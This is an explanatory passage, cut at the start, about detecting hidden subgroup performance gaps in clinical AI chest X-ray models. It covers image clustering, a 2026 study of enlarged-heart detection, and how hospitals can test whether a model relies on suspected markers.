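But the 20 groups must include the faulty one, and someone must have labelled it. Nobody had labelled the chest drains or the abnormal hips. A doctor would have to look through about 1,000 diseased cases to find 50 of an unrecorded subtype, and would first need a reason to look for it.

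Software can suggest groups that the records don't identify. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used 22,281 chest X-rays to test a model that detects enlarged hearts. Across groups defined by recorded facts, such as age, race or the angle of the X-ray, sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60%. Across 15 groups that software formed by clustering the images, it ranged from 10% to 98%. This range was wider partly because the clustering also used the model's own predictions. In the group with 98% sensitivity, the model called nearly every image positive, and its specificity was 2%.

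The researchers could describe some of the groups, including one with many pacemakers, but others had no obvious common feature. A hospital could still send images from those groups to a specialist, since the software can assign new images to them. This method uses the model's predictions and a separate image network, so it doesn't require looking inside the model under test either.

Inspection is most useful where there are too few cases to test. A hospital with three stored examples of a subtype cannot measure the model's sensitivity on it, but if it suspects that the model relies on a certain marker, it can add that marker to 200 normal X-rays and see whether the model's answers change. If the hospital has the model's weights but no specific suspicion, it can train image generators against the model, though nobody has yet shown that this finds more real faults than reviewing errors and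 clustering images.
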